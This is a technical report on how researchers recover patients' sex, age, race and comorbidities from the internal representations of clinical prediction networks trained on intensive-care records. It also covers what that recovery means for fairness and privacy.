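# Recovering sex, age, race and illness from the internal features of clinical prediction models, and what it means for fairness

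## Patient records, learned representations and blinding

Clinical prediction models estimate what will happen to a patient, such as whether she will die in hospital or need a ventilator. Many recent ones are neural networks trained on electronic health records (EHRs), which contain patients' measurements, test results, diagnoses, treatments and notes. Researchers can often recover a patient's sex, age or race from the numbers a network computes on its way to a prediction, even when developers have left these attributes out of the input data, expecting the network to then treat patients from different groups alike. How concerning this is depends on where the information comes from and whether the prediction uses it.

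### Two public databases

Much of the research relies on two collections of intensive-care records. The older, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), comes from a single teaching hospital in Boston, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a release covering 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2022. The other, eICU, comes from a remote-monitoring service that Philips Healthcare runs for hospitals. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital did not belong to that service, so a model developed on one database can be tested independently on the other.

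Researchers get access to the databases after taking a course on research with human subjects and signing a promise not to identify anyone. The curators have removed names, addresses and the other identifiers that US privacy rules list, and in MIMIC they have shifted every patient's dates into the future. Sex, recorded race and age stay in the files, though the oldest patients share one age category. The databases are useful here because a researcher can withhold race from a model and still look it up afterwards.

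Hospitals did not collect these records for research. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes routine clinical data as "often sporadic and noisy". The recorded times are also approximate. *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) points out that an observation a nurse made at 4:23 may appear in MIMIC as made at 4:00, because of a habit left over from paper charts.

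### From the bedside to a prediction

Suppose a 71-year-old woman enters intensive care with pneumonia. A monitor tracks her heart rate continuously. The laboratory measures her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, perhaps once a day, and her troponin, a marker of heart damage, only if staff suspect heart trouble. In MIMIC-IV, staff recorded heart rate every 1.07 hours on average and one form of troponin every 131 hours, according to Liao and Voldman (2023), in *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care*.

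Most networks need data in a regular grid, which the program METRE builds. It reduces each hour's readings to a single value, removes impossible ones (such as a heart rate of 780), and fills the gaps with estimates. It also flags each value with a 1 if it is real and a 0 if the program supplied it. The flags are included because real readings are more reliable than estimates, but they also partly reveal what the staff chose to measure. METRE codes treatments such as mechanical ventilation as 1 for the hours in which the patient received them and 0 for the rest. It puts age, sex, race and comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) in a separate table, which a developer can attach to the grid or leave out.

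Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, left it aside. Their networks had to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data on 108 variables, or 5,184 numbers for our patient, not counting the flags. They required at least six hours between the end of the 48 hours and the death, so that the networks could not rely on signs of the last emergency measures. According to MIMIC's documentation, the label marks only death during that hospital admission, so a patient who dies a week after going home counts as a survivor.

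*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026) describes the main kinds of network that can process such a grid, from recurrent networks, some of them designed to handle irregular gaps in time, to transformers. A recurrent network processes the hours in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer relates the hours to one another directly. Liao and colleagues tried both, along with a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis. Their recurrent network had three stacked layers. Each layer's summary was a list of 512 numbers, which the layer recomputed every hour from the new input and the previous hour's list. The lowest layer took in the measurements, and each higher layer took in the output of the one below it.

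The top layer's list of 512 numbers is the *representation* of the patient, also called an embedding. It is written *h(x)*, where *x* is her 48 hours of data. Training determines what each number responds to, and nobody assigns it a meaning. The final layer computes two weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one a score for death and one for survival, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability. If survival scores 2.2 higher than death, the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10 percent.

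Training adjusts the weights in all the layers to lower a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network gives our patient a 10 percent risk of death, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if she survives and −ln 0.1, about 2.3, if she dies. The penalty depends only on the final probability, so it doesn't directly limit what else the 512 numbers encode.

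Developers reuse learned representations, so whatever a representation encodes about a patient's sex or race carries over to its later uses. *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (2025) notes that the intermediate layers of a large trained network work as feature extractors, whose output improves predictions on later tasks. Reuse is most extensive with a *foundation model*, which developers train once on broad data so that they can apply its representations to many problems.

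### Blinding and proxies

*Blinding* a model means leaving a protected attribute out of its inputs. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age or race, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The fairness literature also calls blinding "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes.

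Blinding a model to an attribute such as race is appealing because two patients with identical measurements get identical predictions, whatever their race, and a hospital can check the policy without statistics by reading the list of inputs. There is also legal pressure to blind models, though the examples that Wang and colleagues give are not specific to medicine: European data protection law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and US rules require lenders to judge applicants without using race, religion or sex. A developer may also leave out an attribute because it is missing or unreliable in many of the records.

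The difficulty is the *proxy*, an input or combination of inputs that carries information about the attribute left out. Height is a proxy for sex, and a home address can be one for race. Single proxies like these are easy to spot and remove, but combinations are not. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a certain finding occurs in 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other. A patient with that finding is 1.5 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, which is only slightly better than chance. But if five such findings occur independently within each group, a patient who has all five belongs to the first group with odds of 1.5^5, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 percent. With ten findings, the probability is 98 percent. Real measurements overlap, so the true gain is smaller, but a grid of 108 variables over 48 hours contains many weak clues that no one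 reading the input list would think to remove.

### Fairness in the output

Blinding restricts a model's inputs, whereas most other definitions of fairness compare its outputs across groups. Suppose a hospital sends a senior doctor to every patient whose predicted risk of death exceeds 20 percent.

- The **true positive rate** is the share of patients flagged among those who go on to die, and the **false positive rate** is the share flagged among those who survive. A *subgroup gap* is the difference between groups in a rate like these: if the model flags 80 percent of the men who die and 60 percent of the women, the gap in true positive rates is 20 points, and more of the missed deaths than there should be are women's.
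- **Equalized odds** holds when both rates are the same in every group. Equality of opportunity, a weaker condition, asks this of the true positive rate only.
- **Demographic parity** holds when the model flags the same share of each group, whoever later dies.
- **Calibration within groups** holds when predicted risks match real frequencies in each group separately. Of the women whose risk the model puts at 20 percent, about 20 percent should die, and the same for the men.

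A model can meet one of these fairness criteria and fail another. For example, if 20 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger patients die, a model that flags 80 percent of those who die and 10 percent of those who survive in each group satisfies equalized odds exactly. But the senior doctor, who visits the flagged patients, sees 24 older patients and only 17 younger ones, which violates demographic parity. Few clinicians would object, since the older patients were in more danger. Whether to object is less obvious when a difference in death rates itself reflects worse care.

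Anyone who wants to compute these measures must know which group each patient belongs to, so the hospital's files must include race even if the model doesn't use it.

### What the labels mean

Sex, age, race and illness raise different problems. Age predicts death in its own right, and doctors have long used it openly. APACHE, a standard score for the severity of illness in intensive care, has "age" and "chronic health" in its full name. Sex also matters, though less uniformly. For example, normal values of several blood tests differ between men and women. It would be strange to require that a mortality model's representation contain no information about age or sex.

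Even so, the label is only an entry in a patient's record. The MIMIC data paper calls the sex column "administrative gender". Barlas observes that the project's online documentation describes it as genotypical sex, but the hospital is very unlikely to have run a genetic test on every patient. It is unclear how intersex and transgender patients appear in the column.

Recorded race is a social and administrative category, not a biological measurement, and it is the least reliable of the four. US federal standards prefer that people state their own race, so researchers treat self-report as the gold standard, as *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* explains. Hospitals have not always asked patients, and where rules were lax, clerks sometimes judged race by appearance, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining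 in Learning Health Systems*. It also cites a comparison of records with self-report by Klinger and colleagues, in which the records correctly classified 70.9 percent of patients who called themselves Black and 98.8 percent of those who did not. Children's records can be worse. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared records with parents' reports and found an exact match in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the health system.

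In MIMIC, the hospital records race anew at each admission, so the same person's entry may change from one stay to the next. Barlas also criticizes the dataset's documentation for giving too little detail about what the demographic columns mean. Liao and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because other groups had too few records (Hispanic patients made up 3.4 percent of their MIMIC stays), and they acknowledge that this is an oversimplification.

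A model that predicts mortality should account for comorbidities such as kidney failure or severe liver disease, and blinding it to them would usually make no sense. Some comorbidities are sensitive, though. A patient may have good reason to keep dementia or AIDS from an employer, and a representation that reveals such a diagnosis threatens privacy even if it leads to no discrimination. Comorbidity labels also have a clerical origin. In MIMIC, they come from diagnosis codes that trained staff assign for billing after reading the doctors' notes.

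### How a probe works

To find out whether a representation contains information about an attribute, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the attribute from the representation alone. They freeze the network's weights, run each patient's data through the network, and store the representation *h(x)* with the attribute *a* from the patient's record. They then train the probe *g* to predict *a* from *h(x)* and test it on patients whose data was not used to train either the network or the probe.

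If the network were not frozen, it would learn the new task, and the test would not show what information its features held before. The probe is tested on new patients because a classifier with 512 input numbers can memorize many of the patients it was trained on. Liao and colleagues used a probe with two small layers, the first with 128 outputs and the second with two. They split age at the median of 67, so the probe predicted whether a patient was younger than 67.

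They also trained a classifier on the original measurements, which is a sensible control. The representation is computed only from *x*, so it cannot contain more information about the attribute than *x* does (I(a; h(x)) ≤ I(a; x)). But it may put that information in a form that is easier for a small classifier to use.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one because the probe may be too simple to detect the attribute. If two of the 512 numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, a linear probe may find nothing because it can only take a weighted sum, while a probe with an extra layer can detect the pattern. A successful probe shows that the attribute is *recoverable*, meaning that a probe predicts it better than chance, but not that the model *uses* it. A model uses the attribute only if changing its trace in the representation changes the prediction.

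Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. For example, a probe for sex might give three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2, where a higher score means "more likely a woman". The woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

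Accuracy would be misleading here because 89 percent of stays among the Black and White patients in Liao and colleagues' MIMIC cohort belong to White patients. A classifier that always answered "White" would be right 89 percent of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as chance. Errors in recorded race also affect the AUC, though not always in the same direction. Random errors pull it towards 0.5. But if staff who misjudge a patient's race also treat the patient according to that misjudgement, the recorded race will be consistent with the measurements, and a probe can score well at predicting a race the patient would not identify with.

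## Probing networks trained on hospital records

Liao and colleagues, whose networks and probe were the example in the previous section, ran probably the broadest test of what models trained on hospital records retain about patients. They posted the study as a preprint in 2023, and *PLOS Digital Health* published it in October 2024. It covers 38,766 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, each lasting one to ten days. The networks received hourly measurements and treatments, but not the patients' sex, age, race or diagnoses.

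### Eighteen attributes, nine networks

Liao and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer on each of three tasks, making nine networks in all. The first task was to predict death in hospital. The second was to forecast, every hour, the patient's SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) 24 hours ahead. The score runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail. The third task was the same forecast, using only the 18,327 stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The networks performed reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.890 for death and a typical error of 1.45 to 1.72 points for SOFA.

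The team then froze the networks and probed their hidden layers for sex, age, race and 15 comorbidities, including dementia and metastatic cancer. The table gives the AUCs for the seven attributes that the article reports in detail. The middle columns compare the score of a classifier trained on the raw measurements with the lowest and highest scores among the nine networks. The last column gives the scores on eICU.

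| Attribute | Raw series, MIMIC-IV | Hidden layers, MIMIC-IV | Hidden layers, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age (under 67, or 67 and over) | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |
| Congestive heart failure | 0.833 | 0.797–0.822 | 0.686–0.766 |
| Diabetes without complications | 0.831 | 0.765–0.814 | 0.766–0.870 |
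| Renal disease | 0.923 | 0.889–0.916 | 0.790–0.832 |
| Severe liver disease | 0.946 | 0.916–0.941 | 0.837–0.894 |

(The table omits one heart-failure score of 0.833, which lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint.)

Probe scores varied little with the network's architecture or task. For race, the mortality networks scored 0.798 to 0.810, and the SOFA networks trained on the same patients scored 0.789 to 0.807. If a network kept information about race because it helped with one prediction, the two tasks might well have produced different scores. Their similarity suggests that much of the information was carried over from the input measurements. But organ failure and death are closely related, so the comparison is not conclusive.

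To test whether these results were specific to one Boston hospital, Liao and colleagues ran eICU data from other US hospitals through the same networks and probes without retraining them. The AUCs now ranged from 0.654 to 0.894. The AUCs for sex fell most, by 0.172 in the worst case. Those for race fell less. The mortality transformer, which had the highest AUC for race in Boston, dropped from 0.810 to 0.767. Training the networks and probes on eICU and testing them on MIMIC-IV gave a similar range, 0.692 to 0.884.

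Some of the decline may come from missing data. Liao and Voldman, who built the extraction program METRE, could not find 15 of its variables in eICU and left those columns empty. The labels may differ too, because the two databases use different versions of the diagnosis codes, and the diabetes label may not cover quite the same patients in each. This may be why, in one of the recurrent networks, the AUC for diabetes rose from 0.809 in Boston to 0.858 on eICU, although the probe had not changed.

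### The raw data set the limit

In MIMIC-IV, the classifier trained on raw measurements predicted every attribute better than classifiers trained on the hidden layers. In principle this had to happen because, as noted earlier, a representation holds no more information about an attribute than the data it is computed from. This theorem is called the *data-processing inequality*.

The proof is short. The mutual information I(a; x) measures, in bits, how much a patient's data *x* reduces uncertainty about an attribute *a*. The chain rule of information theory gives two ways to write the information that *x* and the representation *h* together carry about *a*:

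I(a; x, h) = I(a; x) + I(a; h | x)

I(a; x, h) = I(a; h) + I(a; x | h)

The term I(a; h | x) is the information about *a* that *h* adds once *x* is known. A frozen network computes *h* from *x* alone, so this term is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives I(a; h) = I(a; x) − I(a; x | h). Since I(a; x | h) is never negative, I(a; h) can't exceed I(a; x).

The same holds for AUC, for a simpler reason. A probe *g* applied to the representation *h(x)* computes *g(h(x))*, which is itself a classifier of the raw data, so the best possible classifier of the raw data is at least as good as the best possible probe. But a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one, so the 0.833 that one classifier reached for race is not a hard ceiling.

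Training a network to predict death therefore cannot create information about race, because the measurements already contain at least as much as the network's features. The theorem doesn't determine how much of that information a network discards, but here it was very little. For race, the raw classifier's AUC was 0.333 above the chance level of 0.5, and the best network kept 0.310 of that margin, or 93 percent. For sex and age, the figure was 98 percent. These percentages are only a rough gauge, because AUC doesn't measure information in bits.

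Liao and colleagues also fed all 18 attributes directly to the convolutional network that predicted SOFA in sepsis patients, at points ranging from the input to the last layers. The typical error was 1.69 points without the attributes and 1.69 or 1.70 with them. In another version, they penalized large weights in the branches that carried the attributes, and those weights shrank by two to seven orders of magnitude. They conclude that the measurements already contain the static information.

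The result fits that conclusion, but if *y* is the future SOFA score, it suggests only that I(y; a | x) is close to zero. That is true when *x* reveals *a*, but also when *a* has no bearing on *y* once *x* is known. The second explanation is a serious possibility for SOFA, because the score summarizes measurements such as creatinine and platelet counts, and today's values strongly predict tomorrow's. The shrinking weights are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalty applied only to the branches with static data and would have shrunk them somewhat anyway. Mortality would have been a better outcome to test, because age predicts death in its own right.

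### Probe capacity and baselines

Liao and colleagues' probe was small for a neural network, but it had about 66,000 adjustable numbers when applied to the recurrent network's representation, and the whole cohort has only 29,655 stays by Black or White patients. Testing on held-out data guards against memorization, but a flexible probe may still compute the attribute on its own instead of finding it ready-made in the representation. In the extreme case where the representation merely rearranges the input, a powerful probe would do exactly as well as a classifier of the raw data, and its success would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

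In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention* (2023), Thakur, Zhu and colleagues used a single linear layer as their probe. For each attribute, it could only compute a weighted sum of the network's features plus a constant, using 256 weights for the recurrent network. They trained five architectures on each of three databases. On MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston data (21,156 stays), and on a public collection of 8,000 stays from a 2012 competition, the networks used 48 hours of data to predict death. On eICU (122,588 stays), they used 12 hours of data to predict acute respiratory failure.

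The linear probe recovered sex from the networks on all three databases. On eICU it also predicted whether a patient was African-American, Asian, Caucasian or Hispanic, with a separate test for each group. On MIMIC-III the researchers probed the mortality networks for 25 acute and chronic disorders. The average AUC was about 0.7, comparable to the scores of networks trained specifically to recognize the disorders. A weighted sum of the internal features can therefore recover a good part of the information.

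Thakur and colleagues also measured how strongly each disorder was associated with death. Shock and acute kidney failure were much more common among patients who died. Many chronic conditions, including chronic kidney disease, had an odds ratio near 1, meaning they were about as common among those who died as among survivors. The probe detected these conditions too. Information about them could still help a network predict death, because an odds ratio measures each disorder in isolation. For example, a high creatinine reading is less alarming in someone with long-standing kidney disease than in someone whose kidneys worked normally a week ago, so a mortality model could benefit from telling these patients apart.

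Neither study's main results include a probe of the same network before training, which would be a useful baseline. A wide layer with random weights usually preserves much of its input. If a probe recovered race nearly as well from the untrained network, then training had little to do with it, and the network simply retained information about race that was already in its input. A higher score after training would indicate that training had reorganized that information into a more usable form.

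### Scrambling the data before training

The *information bottleneck* principle describes a theoretical ideal in which a representation carries as little information as possible about the input, I(x; h), and as much as possible about the outcome, I(h; y). Ordinary training rewards only information about the outcome, so it doesn't push a network to remove information about a patient's sex.

Thakur and colleagues scrambled the data before training, hoping that networks would then leak less patient information and that hospitals could share the scrambled data without exposing patients. They split each variable's time series into four-hour pieces and applied a random transformation to each piece. One method multiplied the four values in a piece by a fixed 4 × 4 matrix of random numbers, and the other passed them through a small random quantum circuit.

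Both methods reduced the leakage. On MIMIC-III, the probe's score for sex fell by 20 percent with the quantum method and 24 percent with the matrix. The average AUC for the 25 disorders fell by 12.5 and 18.75 percent respectively, which takes a starting value of 0.7 to about 0.61 and 0.57. But the networks became worse at predicting death, by 3.5 percent with the quantum method and 15 percent with the matrix. On the smaller competition dataset, they became 22 percent worse with the matrix.

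A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so someone who knows the matrix can undo the scrambling. By the data-processing inequality, the scrambled data therefore contain exactly as much information about sex and illness as the originals, although that information was harder to extract with the networks and the linear probe. Thakur and colleagues point out that a single pair of original and scrambled records would be enough to work out the matrix. The quantum method is harder to reverse and had the better trade-off between leakage and accuracy. The report later covers methods that remove an attribute from the representation itself, including a disentangling autoencoder from Liao and colleagues.

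### The labels behind the scores

Liao and colleagues used only two-valued labels, which makes some of the scores hard to interpret. For example, they split age at the median of 67, so patients aged 66 and 68 fall into different groups while patients aged 20 and 66 share one. The AUC averages over all pairs of a younger and an older patient, and many of those pairs are as far apart as 40 and 85. A score of 0.869 therefore doesn't show whether a patient's age can be recovered from the representation to within five years or only to within twenty-five. A probe that estimated age in years would have measured this precision.

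The comparison of Black and White patients leaves out 9,111 stays, or 23.5 percent of the cohort. Most of these were stays by patients whose race the hospital recorded as "other" or did not record. The score of 0.810 therefore does not measure how well a probe would do among Hispanic or Asian patients, or how it would classify patients who fit neither the Black nor the White category. Thakur and colleagues' four tests cover more groups, but each only distinguishes one group from all the others combined.

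The raw series predict kidney disease, one of the comorbidities, with an AUC of 0.923, which is about what one would expect given what they contain. The 108 inputs consist of 92 laboratory values and vital signs and 16 treatments. They include creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis for failing kidneys. A doctor who saw only these columns would recognize many of the patients with kidney disease. Doctors also diagnose kidney disease largely from such tests, so the label is not independent of the inputs. The networks that predicted SOFA for the full cohort did slightly better on renal disease (0.914 to 0.916) than the mortality networks (0.900 to 0.908), which makes sense because the kidneys are one of the six organ systems that SOFA rates.

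The high scores for renal and liver disease mainly show that the networks preserved clinical information, as they should. The result for race is more striking, despite its lower score, because none of the 108 variables measures race. The information about race must come from small differences in physiology, illness and care, discussed in the next section.

### What an AUC of 0.81 means for one patient

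An AUC of 0.81 is not enough to tell someone's race reliably when one group is much smaller than the other. In MIMIC-IV, Black patients account for 3,384 of the 29,655 stays by Black or White patients, or 11.4 percent.

If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group, an AUC of 0.81 means that the group averages are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.81), or 1.24, standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Identifying 80 percent of the Black patients then requires a threshold 0.84 standard deviations below their average. That threshold is 0.40 standard deviations above the White average, so 34 percent of White patients would be misclassified as Black.

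In a group of 1,000 patients, 114 are Black and 886 are White. The probe flags 91 of the Black patients and 305 of the White patients, so 23 percent of the 396 flagged patients are Black. That is about twice the 11.4 percent in the whole group, but a flagged patient is still much more likely to be White. Among the patients the probe doesn't flag, about 4 percent are Black.

A stricter threshold is of limited help. If the probe flags only patients who score two standard deviations above the White average, it picks out fewer than 5 percent of all patients, 56 percent of them Black, and misses more than three quarters of the Black patients.

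This is fairly reassuring for privacy. Liao and colleagues warn that recovered attributes could help to re-identify patients in rare subsets, but even perfect knowledge of sex, race and age group would usually leave many candidates. It is less reassuring for fairness, because a model can treat a group unfairly even if its features don't reveal any individual's race with certainty. A gap of 1.24 standard deviations between group averages is large. If a model's risk estimate depended even slightly on the same direction in the representation, it would shift the estimates for Black patients as a group, including those whom no probe could identify as Black.

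### Foundation models that receive demographics

Liao et al. and Thakur et al. studied networks trained for a single prediction. Since then, much of the field has moved to foundation models for health records. These models usually treat a patient's history like a text. Each diagnosis, prescription or test result becomes a *token*, one unit in a sequence, and the network learns to predict the next token or fill in hidden ones. Developers then train a small classifier on the network's representations for each outcome they want to predict.

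That last step is technically a probe, so researchers now routinely probe record models, though nearly always for clinical outcomes. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models on the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. It used linear probes on each model's 768-number representation to predict 14 outcomes, including death, readmission and the onset of several diseases, and compared performance across groups of patients.

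Finding sex or age with a probe would mean little in these six models, because three list demographics among their inputs and the other three take in every kind of data in the record. In CEHR-GPT, for example, each patient's sequence starts with demographic tokens, so recovering sex from the model's representation would show only that the network had kept information it was given. Race also poses a practical problem because it is missing for 61.7 percent of the Columbia patients. Some developers do leave demographic attributes out of record models, as *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* notes.

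*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a foundation model for patient records can recover withheld information, in this case an illness. It examined EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that receives a patient's age and sex and can continue the patient's record token by token. The researchers took the beginning of a patient's record, deleted every code directly related to a stigmatized condition, and had the model generate many possible continuations. They then counted how often the condition appeared.

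With demographics alone, the model did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.548 for infectious diseases, 0.622 for substance abuse and 0.604 for mental illness. With the first 50 codes of the record, the AUCs rose to 0.742, 0.751 and 0.724. The predictions are too weak to expose anything about most patients, but they are strong for a few. For 162 patients, more than 30 percent of the continuations contained substance abuse, and 58 percent of these patients had the diagnosis, compared with under 7 percent of patients overall. This group included only about 8 percent of all patients with the diagnosis.

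Tonekaboni and colleagues interpret these results cautiously. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose record showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. A competent doctor might have suspected the same. In another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls had made a brief visit to the emergency department, and 31 percent of the continuations contained alcohol abuse. Little in the record pointed that way, so the model may have relied on a crude correlation or memorized a training patient. The study also differs from blinding, in which a model never receives the attribute, even during training. The researchers deleted the diagnoses from the prompt, but the model had been trained on records containing such codes and had learned what usually surrounds them.

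### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, and it needs a label for every patient. Several groups have recently tried *sparse autoencoders*, which need no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long learned list. The groups hope that each feature will be interpretable on its own.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied it to FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters trained on coded records. At each layer, FlatASCEND represents a point in the patient's history as a list *h* of 384 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a list *z* of 3,072 numbers, sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and tries to rebuild the original:

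z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize the squared difference between *h* and ĥ. Because the autoencoder can use only 16 features at a time, it has to learn patterns that recur across many patients. A researcher can then name a feature by looking up which events activate it.

At the input layer, nearly half of the features responded to a single type of token. By the sixth layer, the average feature responded to about 30 types. One feature combined a high troponin level with a raised white blood cell count, and it predicted death better than any other single feature. Another responded to three classes of sedative that ventilated patients often receive together.

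Other groups report similar findings. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* describes features in a model trained on MIMIC-IV that match known syndromes and held-out diagnosis labels. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. Of 4,285 features, 397 predicted at least one of 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years later. A representation can therefore contain information about illnesses not yet in the patient's file, which extends the privacy concern beyond existing diagnoses.

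All this supports the earlier finding that networks encode illness in detail. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to detecting race, however, and failing to find a "race feature" with them would prove very little. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that keeping only the largest activations preserves distinct clinical events and discards small, widely spread signals. Such a filter would lose a faint signal scattered over dozens of measurements. In their own test, which predicted death from 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, the full representation reached an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.836 for the autoencoder's features and 0.864 for token counts. The features were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, only 21 percent of the sixth-layer features reappeared.

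This limitation is stronger for the method in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). Yeo, Kang and colleagues analyzed five frozen models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They tied each feature to a handful of variables and a few stretches of time, and used a penalty to push each feature to draw on a single organ system. Four clinicians found the resulting concepts plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40. But if race leaves traces in many organ systems at once, this method could hardly capture it as a single feature.

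### Withheld race in newer models

FlatASCEND would have been a good candidate for a direct test, because it receives tokens for sex and age but none for race, and Sainsbury and colleagues had data on race for the eICU patients. They used these data only to compare accuracy between groups and did not train a probe to predict race. The AUC for predicting death from the full representation was 0.875 among White patients, 0.913 among Black patients and 0.861 among Hispanic patients, but these differences mean little because only 28 Black patients and 10 Hispanic patients died.

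Researchers have probed foundation models for chest X-rays for demographic information, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) did with 15,000 patients. Nobody appears to have published a probe for race on a foundation model for hospital records that never received race as an input. The evidence on withheld race in record models still comes mainly from networks trained for one task on data from US intensive-care units. There is little reason to expect foundation models to retain less information about race. They are trained to predict every kind of event in the record, including events whose frequency differs between groups, so this information is more useful for their task than for that of a network that predicts only death.

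## Where the signal comes from in measurements and care

Liao and colleagues' raw-data classifier predicted race with an AUC of 0.833, although none of its 108 inputs recorded race. Part of that score may come from age. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the emergency department of the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, the median White patient was 55 years old and the median Black patient was 46. Any measurement that changes with age therefore carries some information about race too. To find out whether anything beyond age and illness reveals race, researchers have to compare patients who are alike in both. The same problem complicates the image studies in the next section.

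### Predicting race from four vital signs

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, made such a comparison with eICU data. They matched Black and White patients on sex, age, admission diagnosis and severity of illness, which left 844 patients in each group. They took each patient's first 24 hours of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen). They summarized each vital sign by its average, extremes and variance, counted how often staff had measured it, and trained ordinary classifiers on these summaries. Their results concern the inputs a neural network would receive, because they did not probe a network itself.

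A tuned XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was also 0.74 for Hispanic versus Black patients (222 in each group), and it was 0.67 for Hispanic versus White patients (392 in each group).

The matching allowed ages to differ by up to five years, and the White patients were still older (median age 63 versus 59). The team therefore repeated the test on 1,064 patients matched on exact age, and the AUC rose to 0.78. The rise may be due to chance, but age is unlikely to explain the original result.

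The team trained the same classifier on parts of the data to find where the information came from. The oxygen and blood-pressure rows below also include heart and breathing rate.

| Inputs | AUC, Black or White (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 ± 0.030 |
| Oxygen saturation by pulse oximeter | 0.72 ± 0.028 |
| Oxygen saturation from arterial blood | 0.60 ± 0.023 |
| Blood pressure by arm cuff | 0.64 ± 0.036 |
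| Blood pressure by arterial line | 0.63 ± 0.025 |
| Invasively measured values only | 0.64 ± 0.034 |
| Frequency of measurement only | 0.57 ± 0.019 |

The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger, stands out as a source of the signal. Heart and breathing rate are in both oxygen rows, so they cannot account for the difference between 0.72 and 0.60. The patients' actual oxygen levels were also nearly the same, with a median arterial reading of 97.6 percent for Black patients and 97.4 percent for White patients. The median oximeter readings were 99 percent for Black patients and 98 percent for White patients.

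For blood pressure, by contrast, cuff error is unlikely to explain the difference between groups. The team suspected that this error might vary by group because arm cuffs are hard to use accurately on very large arms. But readings from an arterial line, a thin tube inside an artery, predicted race just as well as cuff readings did.

When the team used only invasive measurements, the AUC was still 0.64, and they could not explain why. They suggest that the severity score may work differently across groups, so that "matched" patients were not equally ill, or that doctors may select patients for an arterial line differently across groups. Every patient in the study had an arterial line, which makes the sample unusual even for intensive care.

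The scores are also imprecise. The standard deviations come from only five rounds of testing, and for the smallest cohort some exceed 0.08. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, scored 0.61 on all the vital signs but 0.73 on the oximeter subset, probably because it overfit when given more information. Differences of a few hundredths between rows therefore mean little.

The strength of the signal varied by diagnosis. Among Black and White patients with sepsis the AUC was 0.71, among those with high blood pressure 0.60, and among those with heart failure 0.50, which is chance. All the classifiers did poorly on heart failure, with scores from 0.50 to 0.57. These subgroups come from an already small cohort, so it is hard to know whether heart failure masks the signal or the classifiers had too few patients to find it.

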